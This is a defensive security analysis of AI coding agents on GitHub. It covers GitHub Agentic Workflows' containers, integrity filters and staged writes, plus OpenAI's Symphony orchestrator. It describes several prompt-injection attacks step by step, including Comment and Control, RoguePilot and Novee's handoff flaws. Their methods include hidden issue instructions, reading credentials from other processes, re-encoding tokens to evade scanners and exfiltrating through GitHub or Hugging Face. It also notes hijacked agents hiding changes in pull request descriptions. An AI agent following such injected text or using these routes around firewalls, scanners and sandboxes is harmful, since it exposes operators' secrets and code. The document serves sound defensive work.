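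The three privileged containers run the firewall, a proxy for model requests, and a tool gateway. GitHub's guarantees depend on all three, as well as on the compiler and the components that carry out writes. The gateway is particularly sensitive because it starts other containers through the host's Docker socket, the control interface for containers. Access to the socket usually gives control of the host, so a serious flaw in the gateway could undo the isolation of everything else.

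### A container without secrets

GitHub set out to give agents no access to secrets. The agent runs in its own container, and the credentials it would normally hold are kept in other containers. It sends model requests to a proxy, which forwards them with the vendor's key. It sends tool requests to a gateway, which is the only component that holds credentials for the tool servers. Code in the agent's container can therefore use the model and tools without having access to their credentials.

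GitHub warns that malicious code in the agent's container could still send its own requests to the model at the operator's expense, because the model proxy does not authenticate callers there. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), in its edition of 1 October, also makes an exception to the "zero secrets" goal. It bars tokens with write access from the agent's environment but permits read-only ones. Such a token may reveal nothing new on a public repository, but on a private one it gives the agent access to private data, the first element of Willison's lethal trifecta.

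GitHub made a compromise on the boundary between workspace and host. Coding agents need compilers, interpreters and other programs that are already on the runner, and many fail in a bare container. Reinstalling everything inside the container would duplicate existing set-up and require more firewall exceptions. In the original design, GitHub made the host's whole file system visible but read-only, covered selected paths with empty directories, and confined the agent to that view.

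The later architecture document describes a permissive mode that exposes only some system directories as read-only but lets the agent write to the host's home and temporary directories. Many programs keep settings and login details in a home directory, and the container alone does not make those files safe to expose. An operator who uses this mode should therefore check what earlier steps leave in that directory.

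The firewall places the agent on a private network and redirects its web requests through a proxy that allows only listed domains. The firewall's setup program gives up its permission to change the routing rules before it launches the agent, so the agent can't inherit that permission. The list can include whole groups of domains, such as those that Python or JavaScript packages need. The list limits where data can go, but the proxy can't use it to tell why the agent is sending the data, and data can still leak through a permitted site that accepts uploads.

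The gateway applies a similar list to tools. An operator can let the agent read issues and search code while leaving out the tool that deletes a repository. Each tool server runs in its own container, so a compromised one cannot read the others' memory. The firewall, proxy and gateway also log what passes through them, so an investigator can reconstruct an attack without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

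### Filters on what the agent reads

The gateway also controls which GitHub content reaches the model. According to GitHub's documentation on integrity filtering, each issue, comment and pull request gets a level based on its author and on whether a maintainer has merged it. Merged work ranks highest, followed by "approved" content from owners, members and collaborators, "unapproved" content from past and first-time contributors, and content from everyone else. The operator sets a minimum level, and the gateway removes anything below it before the results reach the model.

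GitHub changed this part of the design soon after first describing it. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March records that the company replaced an automatic lockdown mode with these levels on 17 March. The default for public repositories became "approved". Four days later, GitHub closed a gap that had exempted public repositories from the filter when a workflow authenticated as a GitHub App.

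Private repositories have no minimum by default. The filter also covers every repository the token can read unless the operator names specific ones. Aident's vendor guide, *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, recommends naming repositories explicitly and keeping organisation-wide personal tokens away from public workflows. Researchers have attacked a workflow built with this system, in a case called GitLost.

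An operator who wants an agent to help with strangers' issues has to lower the minimum. GitHub's sample workflow for repository maintenance sets it to "unapproved" so that the agent can read reports from contributors. A workflow that has to read everything, such as a spam detector, needs the lowest setting, and GitHub advises against applying its output without review. The filter works best for agents that only need input from colleagues.

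Its levels also depend more on who posted an item than on where the content came from. On public repositories, any pull request from the repository's own branches counts as approved under the documented rules. If an agent reads a stranger's issue and opens such a pull request, the next agent will receive text that the stranger influenced, now with a higher trust level than the original issue had. Operators, or collaborators with the triage role, can also promote an outsider's issue by adding a label. The documentation doesn't describe any check for edits made after labeling, so operators should test whether an edited issue stays approved. RyotaK exploited a similar gap in Anthropic's action.

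The system separately sanitizes the text of the issue or comment that starts a run. It removes control characters and links to unlisted domains, shortens very long text, and rewrites HTML tags so that they no longer work as markup. This mostly prevents ordinary code from mishandling the text. Requests in plain English pass through unchanged because the agent has to be able to read bug reports.

Agents can also save notes for later runs in a cache of files. An agent that has read a stranger's issue might save something misleading that a more trusted run later loads. GitHub's *Weekly Update* of 30 March (2026) covers a release in which the system began separating this cache by integrity level. A run that reads less trusted content can load notes from a more trusted run, but the more trusted run cannot load its notes.

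### Staged writes

A staged write is a change that the agent proposes and a separate component checks and carries out. GitHub's version is called safe outputs. To comment on an issue, the agent calls a tool that appears to post the comment. The server behind the tool checks the request's format and saves the request to a file. The server has no access to GitHub's interface, so nothing appears on the issue yet.

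After the agent stops, the workflow transfers the file to other jobs. One uses a model to look for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this job runs by default, though an operator can turn it off, and it blocks every write if it finds a threat or fails to finish. If the requests pass, ordinary code processes them and calls GitHub with a token that the agent never holds and that allows only the kinds of write involved.

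GitHub's May edition of the specification sets the order of the checks:

1. Each request must match the expected format.
2. The number of requests must not exceed the operator's limit for that type.
3. Code cleans the text of titles, descriptions and comments.
4. It removes links to domains outside the permitted list, if the operator has set one.
5. Any other repository that a request names must be on an explicit list.
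6. References to issues that the same run is creating must resolve to real ones.

The code calls GitHub only after that. If the limit is three pull requests and the agent proposes four, the system rejects all four, so a stranger who persuades the agent to flood the tracker gains nothing by exceeding the limit. If the operator configures no outputs, the agent can create one issue per run.

Some of these checks catch both failures described earlier. They reject malformed repository names, which don't match the required pattern, and valid names that a hijacked model chose but the operator did not list. The October edition adds a similar check on the issue or pull request that the agent tries to change. Unless the operator allows any target, the code ignores the agent's choice and takes the target from the settings or the event that started the run. This prevents an agent working on one customer's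 issue from posting on another's.

By default, GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* also blocks code changes to a project's package lists, instruction files and repository security settings. An operator can instead have the system open an issue so that a person can apply the change by hand. These restrictions make it harder for a hijacked agent to use its pull request to rewrite the instructions for later agents.

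Between May and October, GitHub also moved the server that records the agent's requests into its own isolated container. In the May edition, the server ran in the same environment as the agent, where malicious code could presumably have altered the file directly and bypassed the first format check. In both editions, the main protection came from keeping the write token and the later checks in separate jobs.

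The checks do not test whether a permitted change is a good idea. GitHub acknowledges that the agent may stay within all the configured limits and still produce content that looks legitimate but is inappropriate. A single pull request can be well formed, go to the right repository and stay under the limit, yet contain a subtle vulnerability. Only the detection model or a human reviewer could then catch it, and human review is optional. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that operators can configure outputs to publish content or merge pull requests automatically. GitHub's FAQ adds that operators can grant direct write permissions or add custom jobs, but that these are separate trust boundaries. The protections of staged writes do not automatically extend to them.

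All of this comes from GitHub's own documents. The specification, still a working draft, sets out what the system must do, which is weaker evidence than an independent test of what it does. Before relying on the design, operators can run a script from GitHub that checks compiled workflows for some of the required properties, including that the agent's job has no write permissions.

### From pull request to build system

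Testing a proposed change means running code whose author may be hostile. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the company's handling of this risk depends on the event that starts the workflow. For the usual event, GitHub runs the workflow file from the pull request, which an outsider may have edited. For pull requests from forks, it therefore provides a read-only token, withholds other secrets and may require a maintainer's approval.

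The second event, `pull_request_target`, runs the workflow file from the main branch and gives it secrets and a token that can write to the repository. This is safe as long as the workflow only runs the maintainers' code, for example to label a new pull request. It becomes dangerous if a maintainer adds steps that fetch and then build or test the contributor's code. That code then runs with access to the repository's secrets, even though the contributor never changed the workflow.

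On 18 June 2026, GitHub announced a change that tightens this boundary by stopping its standard checkout step from fetching a fork's code in these workflows. The change does not cover code that a workflow fetches by other means, or workflows triggered by other events, such as a new comment. A new default policy, which applies only to public repositories, will block `pull_request_target` altogether in affected repositories from 2 December 2026 unless their owners allow it. Until then, the policy only records which runs it would have blocked.

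Data could also cross this boundary through a shared cache, even when two workflows had no direct connection. Build systems save downloaded packages and other files in the cache so that later runs finish sooner. Before June 2026, a workflow influenced by an outsider could save a harmful file there, and a trusted workflow could later load and run it. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that if people without write access can start a workflow, that workflow can now read the main branch's cache but not change it. Operators can override this restriction, which brings the risk back.

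Many of these protections apply only when the code comes from a fork or an outsider starts the workflow. The example company's agents push branches to the company's own repository with the company's token, so neither condition is met, and the build system trusts their code as much as an employee's. A stranger who files an issue may therefore get code into a build with access to secrets, which a build of the stranger's own pull request would not normally have.

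GitHub's own coding agent avoids this by default, because workflows don't run until someone with write access approves them. The example company could get a similar result with the rules GitHub introduced in June 2026, which let an account write code without being able to start workflows. It would give its agents their own account and let that account push branches. Employees would start the builds, but they would first have to read the agent's changes, including the tests, because the build runs those too.

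## How can secrets and private code get out?

A hijacked agent could also find something worth stealing in places other than a build that runs with secrets. A leak happens only if the agent can read the secret or private code and some channel carries it to a person outside.

### What the agent's environment may expose

| What the agent might read | Why it is there | What a thief could do with it |
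|---|---|---|
| Model API key | The harness needs it to send requests to the model's vendor | Run models at the operator's expense |
| Repository token | The agent's work involves fetching code and pushing branches | Read or change whatever the token covers |
| Cloud credentials | Workflows use them to deploy software or test it against live services | Get into the company's servers, databases and stored files |
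| Private source code | The agent works on it | Copy it, or search it for vulnerabilities and passwords |
| Build logs | Agents read them to find out why a build failed | Find credentials and internal addresses that some program printed |

An agent's access to secrets and private code depends on how the operator has set it up. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, GitHub's agent can access only the repository where it is creating a pull request. It receives only the secrets that someone has added to a separate environment for the agent, not the repository's ordinary workflow secrets.

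A secret that the agent never received could still leak when a maintainer approves a build of the agent's code. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan compares Copilot with Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's dependencies. Because Dependabot's updates bring in outside code, workflows that start from its pull requests get a read-only token and their own set of secrets. Khan objects that GitHub runs workflows for Copilot's pull requests with more privileges and relies on a person's approval alone.

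### Secrets that stay on the machine

Programs often receive credentials as environment variables, which are named values that a program gets when it starts. By default, a program passes copies of its environment variables to every program it starts. A harness can leave the credentials out of the copy it gives to the agent's shell, the program that runs the agent's commands. But the harness keeps its own copy because it needs the credentials to work.

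On a typical Linux machine, a program can read the environment variables of other programs that run under the same user account. Even if the key isn't in the agent's own shell, the agent may find it in the environment of the harness, or of a tool server that the harness started with a full set of credentials. The agent may also find login details that earlier steps left in files.

Removing a secret from the agent's settings therefore deletes only one copy. To protect the others, the operator has to run the agent under a separate account or in a separate container, so that the operating system stops the agent from reading the harness's memory or files. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses separate containers for this reason.

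### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published three attacks under the name Comment and Control. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his report. Text in pull requests and issues led agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal credentials through GitHub itself, so the attacker did not need a server. Guan describes a separate attack on each agent, with different entry points, whereas Vaughan (2026) writes in *Comment and Control* that a single pull request title hijacked all three.

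The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic workflow that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It copied the pull request's title directly into the prompt, put no limits on Claude's tools, and started Claude with all of the workflow's environment variables. Instructions in the title got Claude to collect credentials and include them in its findings. The workflow published those findings as a comment, so Claude did not need permission to post. The credentials also appeared in the workflow's log, where few maintainers would look.

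By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from forks, so an outsider could carry out this attack only on a repository whose maintainer has chosen a more privileged trigger. Guan says such repositories exist but does not estimate how many.

Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on the other two attacks. Google's workflow for Gemini CLI put an issue's title, description and comments into the prompt. An issue with a few follow-up comments led Gemini to post its own API key as a public comment. The rule about forks does not prevent this attack, because an issue belongs to the repository where someone files it.

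GitHub's Copilot agent had the most protection. Someone with write access had to assign the issue, and three further defences stood between the agent's commands and the outside world. Guan's issue displayed a harmless request and contained other instructions that GitHub did not display. After a maintainer assigned it, the attack passed each defence in turn:

1. A filter removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell. The harness and an MCP server on the same machine kept theirs, and the agent read four credentials from the MCP server.
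2. A scanner checked the agent's changes for secrets before the harness pushed them. It looked for the standard prefixes of GitHub tokens, and the agent had saved the credentials in a form that did not contain them.
3. A firewall blocked unknown addresses, but it had to allow GitHub. The credentials left in an ordinary commit on a pull request, and the attacker downloaded them from there.

The vendors' responses addressed only parts of the problem. Anthropic blocked the program Guan used to read the credentials and added security advice to its documentation, but maintained that the workflow "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that another common program can read the same information, so he recommends listing the tools an agent may use instead of those it may not. Google accepted the report and paid for it, but Guan does not describe a fix. GitHub replied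 that the exposure was a known consequence of its design and that it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

GitHub now documents two measures relevant to the attack. It removes text hidden in HTML comments before the agent sees the issue, and it does not let the agent run Git commands directly. The first measure gives the person assigning an issue a better chance of spotting an attack, though an attacker can still write instructions in plain view and hope that nobody reads to the end. Neither measure separates the agent's commands from the processes that hold credentials.

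Guan used a test repository for the Claude attack, so the result doesn't show how well such attacks work on real projects. Some evidence from real projects came in August 2026, when the security firm Novee presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, under their default configurations. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that, in the Claude Code case, a public issue could get code to run on the runner and potentially expose API tokens. If the vendors' own set-ups had this problem, careless operators cannot be the only cause.

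### RoguePilot

In February 2026, Orca Security, which sells a cloud security platform, published an attack called RoguePilot on GitHub Codespaces. A codespace is a ready-made development environment in the cloud, and a developer can open one directly from an issue. The attack crossed five boundaries:

1. **From issue to prompt.** When the developer opened the codespace, Copilot received the issue's description as its prompt straight away. The description included instructions that GitHub did not display, and the developer did not have to type anything.
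2. **From pull request to workspace.** The instructions directed the agent to fetch a pull request that the attacker had prepared. This looked like a normal step, since the issue referred to that pull request. Among its files was a symbolic link, an entry that points to a file somewhere else on the machine.
3. **From workspace to the rest of the machine.** Copilot's file tools were supposed to stay inside the workspace. The link itself was inside, so the tool opened it without checking where it led, which was a file containing the repository token.
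4. **From codespace to network.** The agent created a data file that named a web address for its schema, a description of the file's format. The editor fetched that address automatically, and the request carried the token to the attacker's server.
5. **From token to repository.** GitHub accepted the token, which could both read and write, and the attacker was able to take over the repository.

The model only wrote a file in its own workspace, which it had permission to do, and a convenience feature of the editor then sent the data out. A check on the agent's web requests alone would have missed this, so a list of a coding agent's egress channels has to include programs that react to the files it writes.

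Orca recommends that vendors treat issue text as untrusted, stop feeding it to agents automatically, refuse to follow links that lead out of the workspace, restrict automatic schema downloads, and give tokens less scope and a shorter lifetime. These measures address every crossing except the second, in which the agent fetched the attacker's pull request. Automatic schema downloads were already a known risk. An Orca researcher had helped find a similar flaw in Cursor, another coding tool, and Cursor responded by turning the downloads off by default.

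GitHub patched RoguePilot after Orca reported it, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Orca does not say which of the five crossings GitHub closed. Closing any one of the first four would have stopped this attack, but attackers could still use the rest in another attack.

### Why blocking unknown addresses does not close egress

An outbound allowlist, which limits the addresses an agent can connect to, stops a hijacked agent from connecting directly to an attacker's server. But a coding agent still needs access to its repository and issue tracker to deliver work. If the repository is public, anyone can read its comments, commits and pull requests, and usually its build logs, so an attacker can collect any secrets or private code the agent publishes there.

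A private repository is safer in this respect because outsiders cannot read what the agent writes there. The example company loses that advantage because its shared token lets an agent copy private code into a pull request on the public repository while connecting only to GitHub.

Deleting the comment or pull request does not undo the leak, because GitHub emails comments to people who follow an issue, and outside archives keep copies of public activity. A company can revoke a leaked credential, but it can't make leaked source code private again.

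Package downloads add more sites to the list. The documented default allowlist for GitHub's agent includes package registries for a dozen programming languages, as well as operating-system packages, container registries and sites that supply web browsers. Agents need many of these to build and test software. But some let anyone open an account and publish, so a permitted connection can lead to an attacker.

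Even a download can leak data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces an advisory about Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models and files, so the tool could fetch any page there without asking the user. Restrictions on the agent's tools did not apply to these requests either. Hugging Face counts downloads, so a hijacked agent could pass data to an attacker by choosing which of the attacker's files to request. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity (6.5 out of 10) and credits Novee with the report. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

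More specific entries reduce this kind of risk. In GitHub's firewall, an entry for a domain also allows all of its subdomains, while an entry for a full web address allows only that path and anything below it. A company that needs one project's packages can therefore allow only that project's path. Individual repositories can add their own entries by default, but organisation owners can stop them from doing so.

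GitHub says its firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not to MCP servers or the set-up steps that prepare the runner. It also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible. An unfamiliar address in that warning gives reviewers an early sign that the agent has been hijacked.

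A leak can also happen outside the runner. eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* describes an attack on Copilot Chat, GitHub's conversational assistant, which runs with the permissions of the person using it. Hidden text in a pull request's description could get the assistant to read that person's private repositories and leak code or secrets without triggering conventional network controls. A firewall on a build machine would not have stopped the attack. GitHub has fixed the flaw.

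### What remains possible under each control

| Control | What it prevents | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Use of a stolen token after it expires | Use the token during the run, or send it to someone who uses it at once |
| Token limited to one repository | Access to the operator's other repositories | Read or change whatever the token covers in that one |
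| Credential held by a proxy | Theft of the credential itself | Have the proxy make any request that it allows |
| Outbound allowlist | Direct connections to addresses that are not on the list | Send data through GitHub or another permitted site |
| Secret scanning | Publication of credentials in a form the scanner recognises | Publish an altered credential, or private code |

Giving a token a short lifetime helps most when the attacker is slow to use it. A token that expires at the end of a run is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. In RoguePilot, however, the token reached the attacker's server as soon as the agent created the file, and a program waiting there could have used it within seconds. Model API keys often work until someone revokes them.

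RoguePilot also shows that a token for a single repository can be enough for a takeover. Orca describes the token as usually limited to the repository in use, but it could write as well as read. A read-only token would have prevented the takeover but would not have kept a private repository's code secret.

Secret scanning works best against accidental leaks, such as a key that a developer commits by mistake and has no reason to disguise. A hijacked agent can change the form of a credential before leaking it, as Copilot did in Guan's attack. Private source code is even harder to catch because it looks like any other code, so a scanner has no standard pattern to search for.

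### What a credential proxy does and does not hide

A credential proxy, such as the one GitHub Agentic Workflows uses for model requests, keeps the key away from the agent, so the agent cannot print it in a comment or send it to an attacker. A proxy would have protected the model keys in the first two Comment and Control attacks, provided it ran somewhere the agent could not inspect.

A hijacked agent can still use the key through the proxy, for example to run up the operator's model bill. Similarly, GitHub's coding agent cannot run Git commands, so the harness pushes its commits. If a hijacked agent puts private data in a commit and the scanner does not recognise it, the harness will publish the data.

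Suppose the example company moved its shared token into a proxy. An agent working on a stranger's issue could request a file from a private repository, and the proxy would add the token and return the file. The agent could then open a pull request containing that file on the public repository, and the proxy would add the token again. Both requests would be valid, and the private code would become public even though the token never left the proxy.

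The proxy still limits the damage in other ways. The attacker can act only through the agent, and only until the run ends, whereas a stolen token works from anywhere until it expires. The operator can also log each request and cap how many the agent can make. To prevent the leak itself, the proxy would have to check which repository each request concerns and refuse access to private ones whenever a public issue started the run.

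The company could get the same result more simply by giving those runs a token that covers only the public repository, and by keeping private code and build logs off the machines they use. A hijacked agent could still publish anything it had through GitHub, but it would have no private code to publish. It would still need access to the model, so the model's API key should stay behind a proxy with a spending limit. Other agents could work on the two private repositories in separate runs, using issues that only employees can write. Those agents would still install packages from strangers, so the allowlist and scanner would still be worth having for them.

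## What harm can the agent's code, pull requests and tracker updates do?

An agent with no secrets to leak can still do damage through the work it produces. An attacker can use that work to alter something the operator relies on, which harms integrity, or to stop people from using or maintaining it, which harms availability. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, from the cloud security company Wiz, starts from the same assumption as NVIDIA's rule and leaves defenders with two tasks, controlling who supplies the input and limiting the "blast radius". At the example company, the blast radius covers all the code, pull requests and tracker updates that its agents write.

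### Code

An agent can bring an attacker's code into a product by adding a dependency. The attacker publishes a package and files a bug report that makes the package look like the obvious fix. If the agent adds it, the pull request contains only the package's name, not its code. If the project accepts updates automatically, the attacker can also keep the package harmless until after the review and then release a malicious update.

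An attacker may prefer to have the agent remove or weaken the tests, input checks or scanner settings that catch a project's mistakes. The agent can give a reason that sounds sensible, for example that a check rejects valid input. The change adds no vulnerability by itself, but it lets a later one through, perhaps in a different pull request from a different account.

A changed build script can do damage before anyone runs the finished program, because it runs on the build system and on the machine of every developer who builds the project. It can also alter the finished program without changing the source code that reviewers read. In the GitInject tests, an agent moved a release tag to unreviewed code, so anyone downloading that version would have received the unreviewed code. The Cline incident ended with the public release of a malicious package.

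If the agent can push to the main branch, the attacker doesn't need anyone to merge a pull request. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026), one risk of the flaws that RyotaK reported in Anthropic's action was that an attacker could push malicious code to any repository running the vulnerable workflow.

### Pull requests

Opening a pull request may start a build before anyone has reviewed the change. The example company's build system gives an agent's branch the same level of trust as an employee's. If its builds can publish packages or deploy test versions, a hijacked agent can do so before anyone has read its code, and closing the pull request afterwards won't reverse what the build did.

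The agent also writes the pull request description, which the reviewer reads first. If hijacked, it could describe a loosened access check as a tidy-up or not mention the change at all. Blockchain News, reporting on a test of Codex by NVIDIA's red team, says that project configuration files can manipulate an agent into concealing its actions. The operator can make the reviewer less dependent on the description by having ordinary code list new packages, deleted tests and altered build files at the top of every pull request. That code works from the change itself, so the agent cannot omit anything from the list.

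Misleading text can affect other models too. Many projects have an AI reviewer that reads a pull request's description and code. According to Blockchain News, an injection in a code comment can pass from one AI system to the next in a workflow.

### Tracker updates as a privilege

In an automated project, changing an issue's fields can trigger other actions, so permission to edit issues can be riskier than it sounds. The security firm Aikido describes hijacked agents using their built-in issue-editing tools to take privileged actions in a repository, and reports that real workflows have this weakness.

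| Update | What it can set off | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an issue to another state | An orchestrator starts or stops an agent, or another workflow deploys or merges code | Work begins that no employee approved |
| Adding an approval label | A filter or workflow treats the issue as vetted | A stranger's text reaches agents that should not read it |
| Closing a report | Maintainers stop looking at it | A real vulnerability stays open |
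| Posting a public comment | Customers take it as the company's advice | They turn off a protection or install a false fix |
| Creating many items | Maintainers have to read and sort them | Genuine reports wait, and some get lost |

If a hijacked agent wrongly closes an issue, the mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. Maintainers work from lists of open issues, and the agent can give a believable reason for closing one, such as calling it a duplicate. The person who filed the issue may protest, but only if they are still following it.

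Flooding works because an item takes less effort to write than to read. A stranger who files 200 issues by hand is easy to spot and block. But if the stranger files one issue that makes an agent file the other 199, those come from the company's own account, and blocking that account also stops the useful agents.

### Symphony's choice over tracker writes

In OpenAI's Symphony specification, the orchestrator only reads the tracker, while the agent posts comments, adds links to pull requests and changes issue states. Kotliarskyi and colleagues recount that early versions kept all the GitHub work in the software around the agent and asked Codex only to change code. They found this too limiting, because the model could also open several pull requests and respond to reviewers, so they gave it more tools. They can now ask it to close old pull requests, but a hijacked agent with the same tools could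 close good ones.

The specification also describes an optional tool, `linear_graphql`, which sends Linear any query or change that the orchestrator's credential allows. OpenAI built it so that agents could work with Linear without holding the access token, but, as with the credential proxy in the previous section, the agent can still use the token's full authority. Each call can contain only one operation, but this doesn't limit what the operation does or which issue it affects. An agent working on a stranger's bug report could therefore edit every issue the credential covers. Even the narrow key assumed in the unofficial fork's security notes, *docs/SECURITY.md*, would let the agent change every issue in that key's projects.

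Symphony also uses issue states to decide when to start and stop agents. At every poll, the orchestrator checks the state of each issue that has an agent. If someone has moved the issue to a finished state, such as "Done" or "Duplicate", the orchestrator stops the agent and deletes its workspace. A hijacked agent could mark another customer's issue as a duplicate and destroy any work that issue's agent hasn't pushed. It could also prevent Symphony from starting work on a "Todo" issue by adding an unfinished blocker to it.

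Ten high-priority issues could delay all other work in Symphony if they keep their agents busy. By default, Symphony runs ten agents at once and takes high-priority issues first. One session can last 20 turns of up to an hour each, and the orchestrator schedules another if the issue is still active when the session ends. A stranger who can set priorities could cause this delay without hijacking an agent, but anyone else would need a hijacked agent with access to the query tool.

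The most serious case is a tracker update that leads to a merge. In OpenAI's workflow, Kotliarskyi and colleagues are confident that once an issue reaches the "Merging" state, the change will get into the main branch without anyone supervising it. If the agent's credential can move an issue to that state, the agent can in effect merge a change by updating the tracker. Whether it can depends on the workflow and credential each operator sets up. The example company's threat model assumes that only employees can merge, and a workflow like this would make that assumption false even if the repository's permissions stayed the same.

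### Symphony's workspace rules and trust boundary

Symphony has three rules for workspaces. The orchestrator must start the agent in the workspace for its issue, every workspace must be inside a common root directory, and the name of each workspace directory may contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens. The orchestrator replaces any other character in the issue identifier with an underscore. These rules protect against harmful identifiers but do not confine the agent's commands, and the specification does not require a strong sandbox beyond what the agent and the operating system already provide.

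OpenAI leaves that decision to whoever builds the system. spinchange's *Literature* (2026), a set of machine-written notes on the specification, quotes it: "Each implementation defines its own trust boundary". According to the notes, each implementation should state whether it is meant for trusted environments and whether it relies on automatic approval, human approval or stricter sandboxing, because workspace isolation does not replace such a policy. The project's README, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, describes Symphony as "a low-key engineering preview for testing in trusted environments". A public tracker is not a trusted environment, so if a stranger's issue hijacks one of the example company's agents, the company is mainly at fault for running the design outside its stated conditions.

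The specification is a draft, and its wording has varied. In OpenAI's post of 27 April 2026, the software "should" try to apply new settings while running, but the architecture guide by Verdent, a company with its own coding product, quotes a version that uses "MUST". A threat model that relies on a particular rule should record which version the team implemented.

### When one run's output becomes another's input

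Those settings are in a repository file called WORKFLOW.md. It holds the agents' prompt, the sandbox policy, and scripts that the orchestrator runs before and after each agent. When the file changes, the orchestrator reloads it without a restart. If a hijacked agent gets a harmless-looking edit to this file merged, it could set the rules for every later agent, and any scripts it added would run with the orchestrator's permissions. An agent that has no sandbox and shares the orchestrator's user account may not need a merge, because it can edit the orchestrator's live copy.

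A hijacked agent can also influence later agents through the workspace. Symphony keeps an issue's workspace after a successful run and reuses it if the issue becomes active again. If a reviewer at the example company sends a hijacked agent's work back for corrections, the next agent starts with the files the hijacked one left, which may include a new instruction file or a modified package. Within a session, all turns share one conversation, so a hostile issue included in the first prompt stays in the conversation until the session ends.

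Agents also create work for each other. At OpenAI, they file issues for improvements they notice. People evaluate and schedule these issues, and other agents pick up many of them. At the example company, every open issue gets an agent without anyone evaluating it first. An agent could therefore refile a stranger's request as an issue from the company's own account, which would pass any check on its author. The same thing happens when an agent relies on a hijacked agent's comment.

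An operator can prevent this by tracking where text came from. Anything an agent writes after reading an outsider's text should have the same trust level as that outsider. GitHub Agentic Workflows already separates its cache by trust level, and an orchestrator could apply the rule to issues and comments by recording which runs had read outsiders' text. However, much of what the example company's agents write would then count as untrusted, since most of their work begins with a customer's report.

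### Novee's findings on Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code

At Black Hat in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security described a case of this kind in OpenAI's own repository. According to Ben Arent's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a workflow for duplicate issues ran Codex twice in one workspace. A classifying agent with strict instructions and no tools read a stranger's issue. Ordinary code then checked its answer, and a labelling agent applied the label using a GitHub token.

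The attack got the classifying agent to write an AGENTS.md file. The agent's answer was still valid, so it passed the check. The labelling agent, which had the token, then started in the same workspace and loaded the file as its own instructions. OpenAI had enforced limits on the classifying agent's answer but not on the files it wrote. An agent with no tools should not have been able to write a file, so the tool restriction evidently did not cover the workspace.

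OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository and made the sandbox read-only. Arent says OpenAI also added AGENTS.md to the list of protected files, whereas Underhill says OpenAI documented the file as untrusted input. The difference matters to other operators because protection stops an agent from writing to the file, while documentation leaves operators to deal with the file themselves. Underhill also reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable.

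Google's repository for Gemini CLI ran an agent on every new issue, whoever filed it, and automatically approved all the agent's tool calls. Google had removed the credentials from the agent's own process, but the agent could read them from the process that started it, much as in Guan's attack on Copilot. A list of permitted commands should have prevented this, but the harness checked the list only when it registered the tools and did not restrict what ran later. According to Arent, a stranger could have gained write access to a repository with over 100,000 stars, whose code ends up on many people's machines. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and, as Underhill reports, changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unattended, even though the change broke existing set-ups.

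Anthropic patched Claude Code three times in about three months, and each time Meged found another way through:

1. A check on commands accepted one part of a Git command as harmless text, but Git treated it as a program to run. An issue in Anthropic's repository could expose every secret in the workflow. Anthropic removed the agent's general access to commands.
2. Claude Code automatically approved some commands because they only read files, but did not confine all of them to the workspace. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, since it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to get data out. Meged found one in a feature that publishes the agent's results, and Anthropic closed it.
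3. The agent could still read the files and could send data out through download counts on Hugging Face, the flaw that Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.163.

Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes the common fault as a handoff in which one component marks something as safe and a later one relies on that mark while holding more authority than the original decision allowed for. A team can check its own system for this fault by listing everything one run leaves for another and comparing the two runs' permissions.

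Novee has a commercial interest in such results, since Meged builds AI agents for penetration testing, but all three vendors changed something in response. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws. The patches do not fix similar workflows that other people wrote, and SC Media reports that Novee found more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations.

### The same hijacked run with direct and staged writes

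Suppose a stranger's bug report hijacks one of the example company's agents. In one setup, the agent writes directly to GitHub and the tracker. In the other, the company uses GitHub's staged writes with the default protections and limits each run to one pull request and one comment.

| What the hijacked agent tries | Direct writes | Staged writes |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hostile package | The package is in the branch, and the build installs it | The system blocks the change to the package list |
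| Open a pull request that puts private code in the public repository | The code becomes public | The pull request goes through if the agent could read the code and the detection model misses it |
| Close another customer's security report | The report closes during the run | The system rejects the request, because the company has not allowed that kind of write |
| Add an approval label to its own issue | Other automation may start at once | The system rejects this for the same reason |
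| File 200 new issues | All 200 appear | None appear |
| Post false advice on its own issue | The comment appears | The comment appears, possibly without its links |
| Delete a test and loosen an input check | Both changes are in the pull request | Both changes are in the pull request, unless the detection model objects |

If a hijacked agent writes directly, its first update may start a second agent while the first is still running, so an employee who notices the attack may have several runs to stop. Staged writes avoid this overlap because they don't appear until the agent has stopped.

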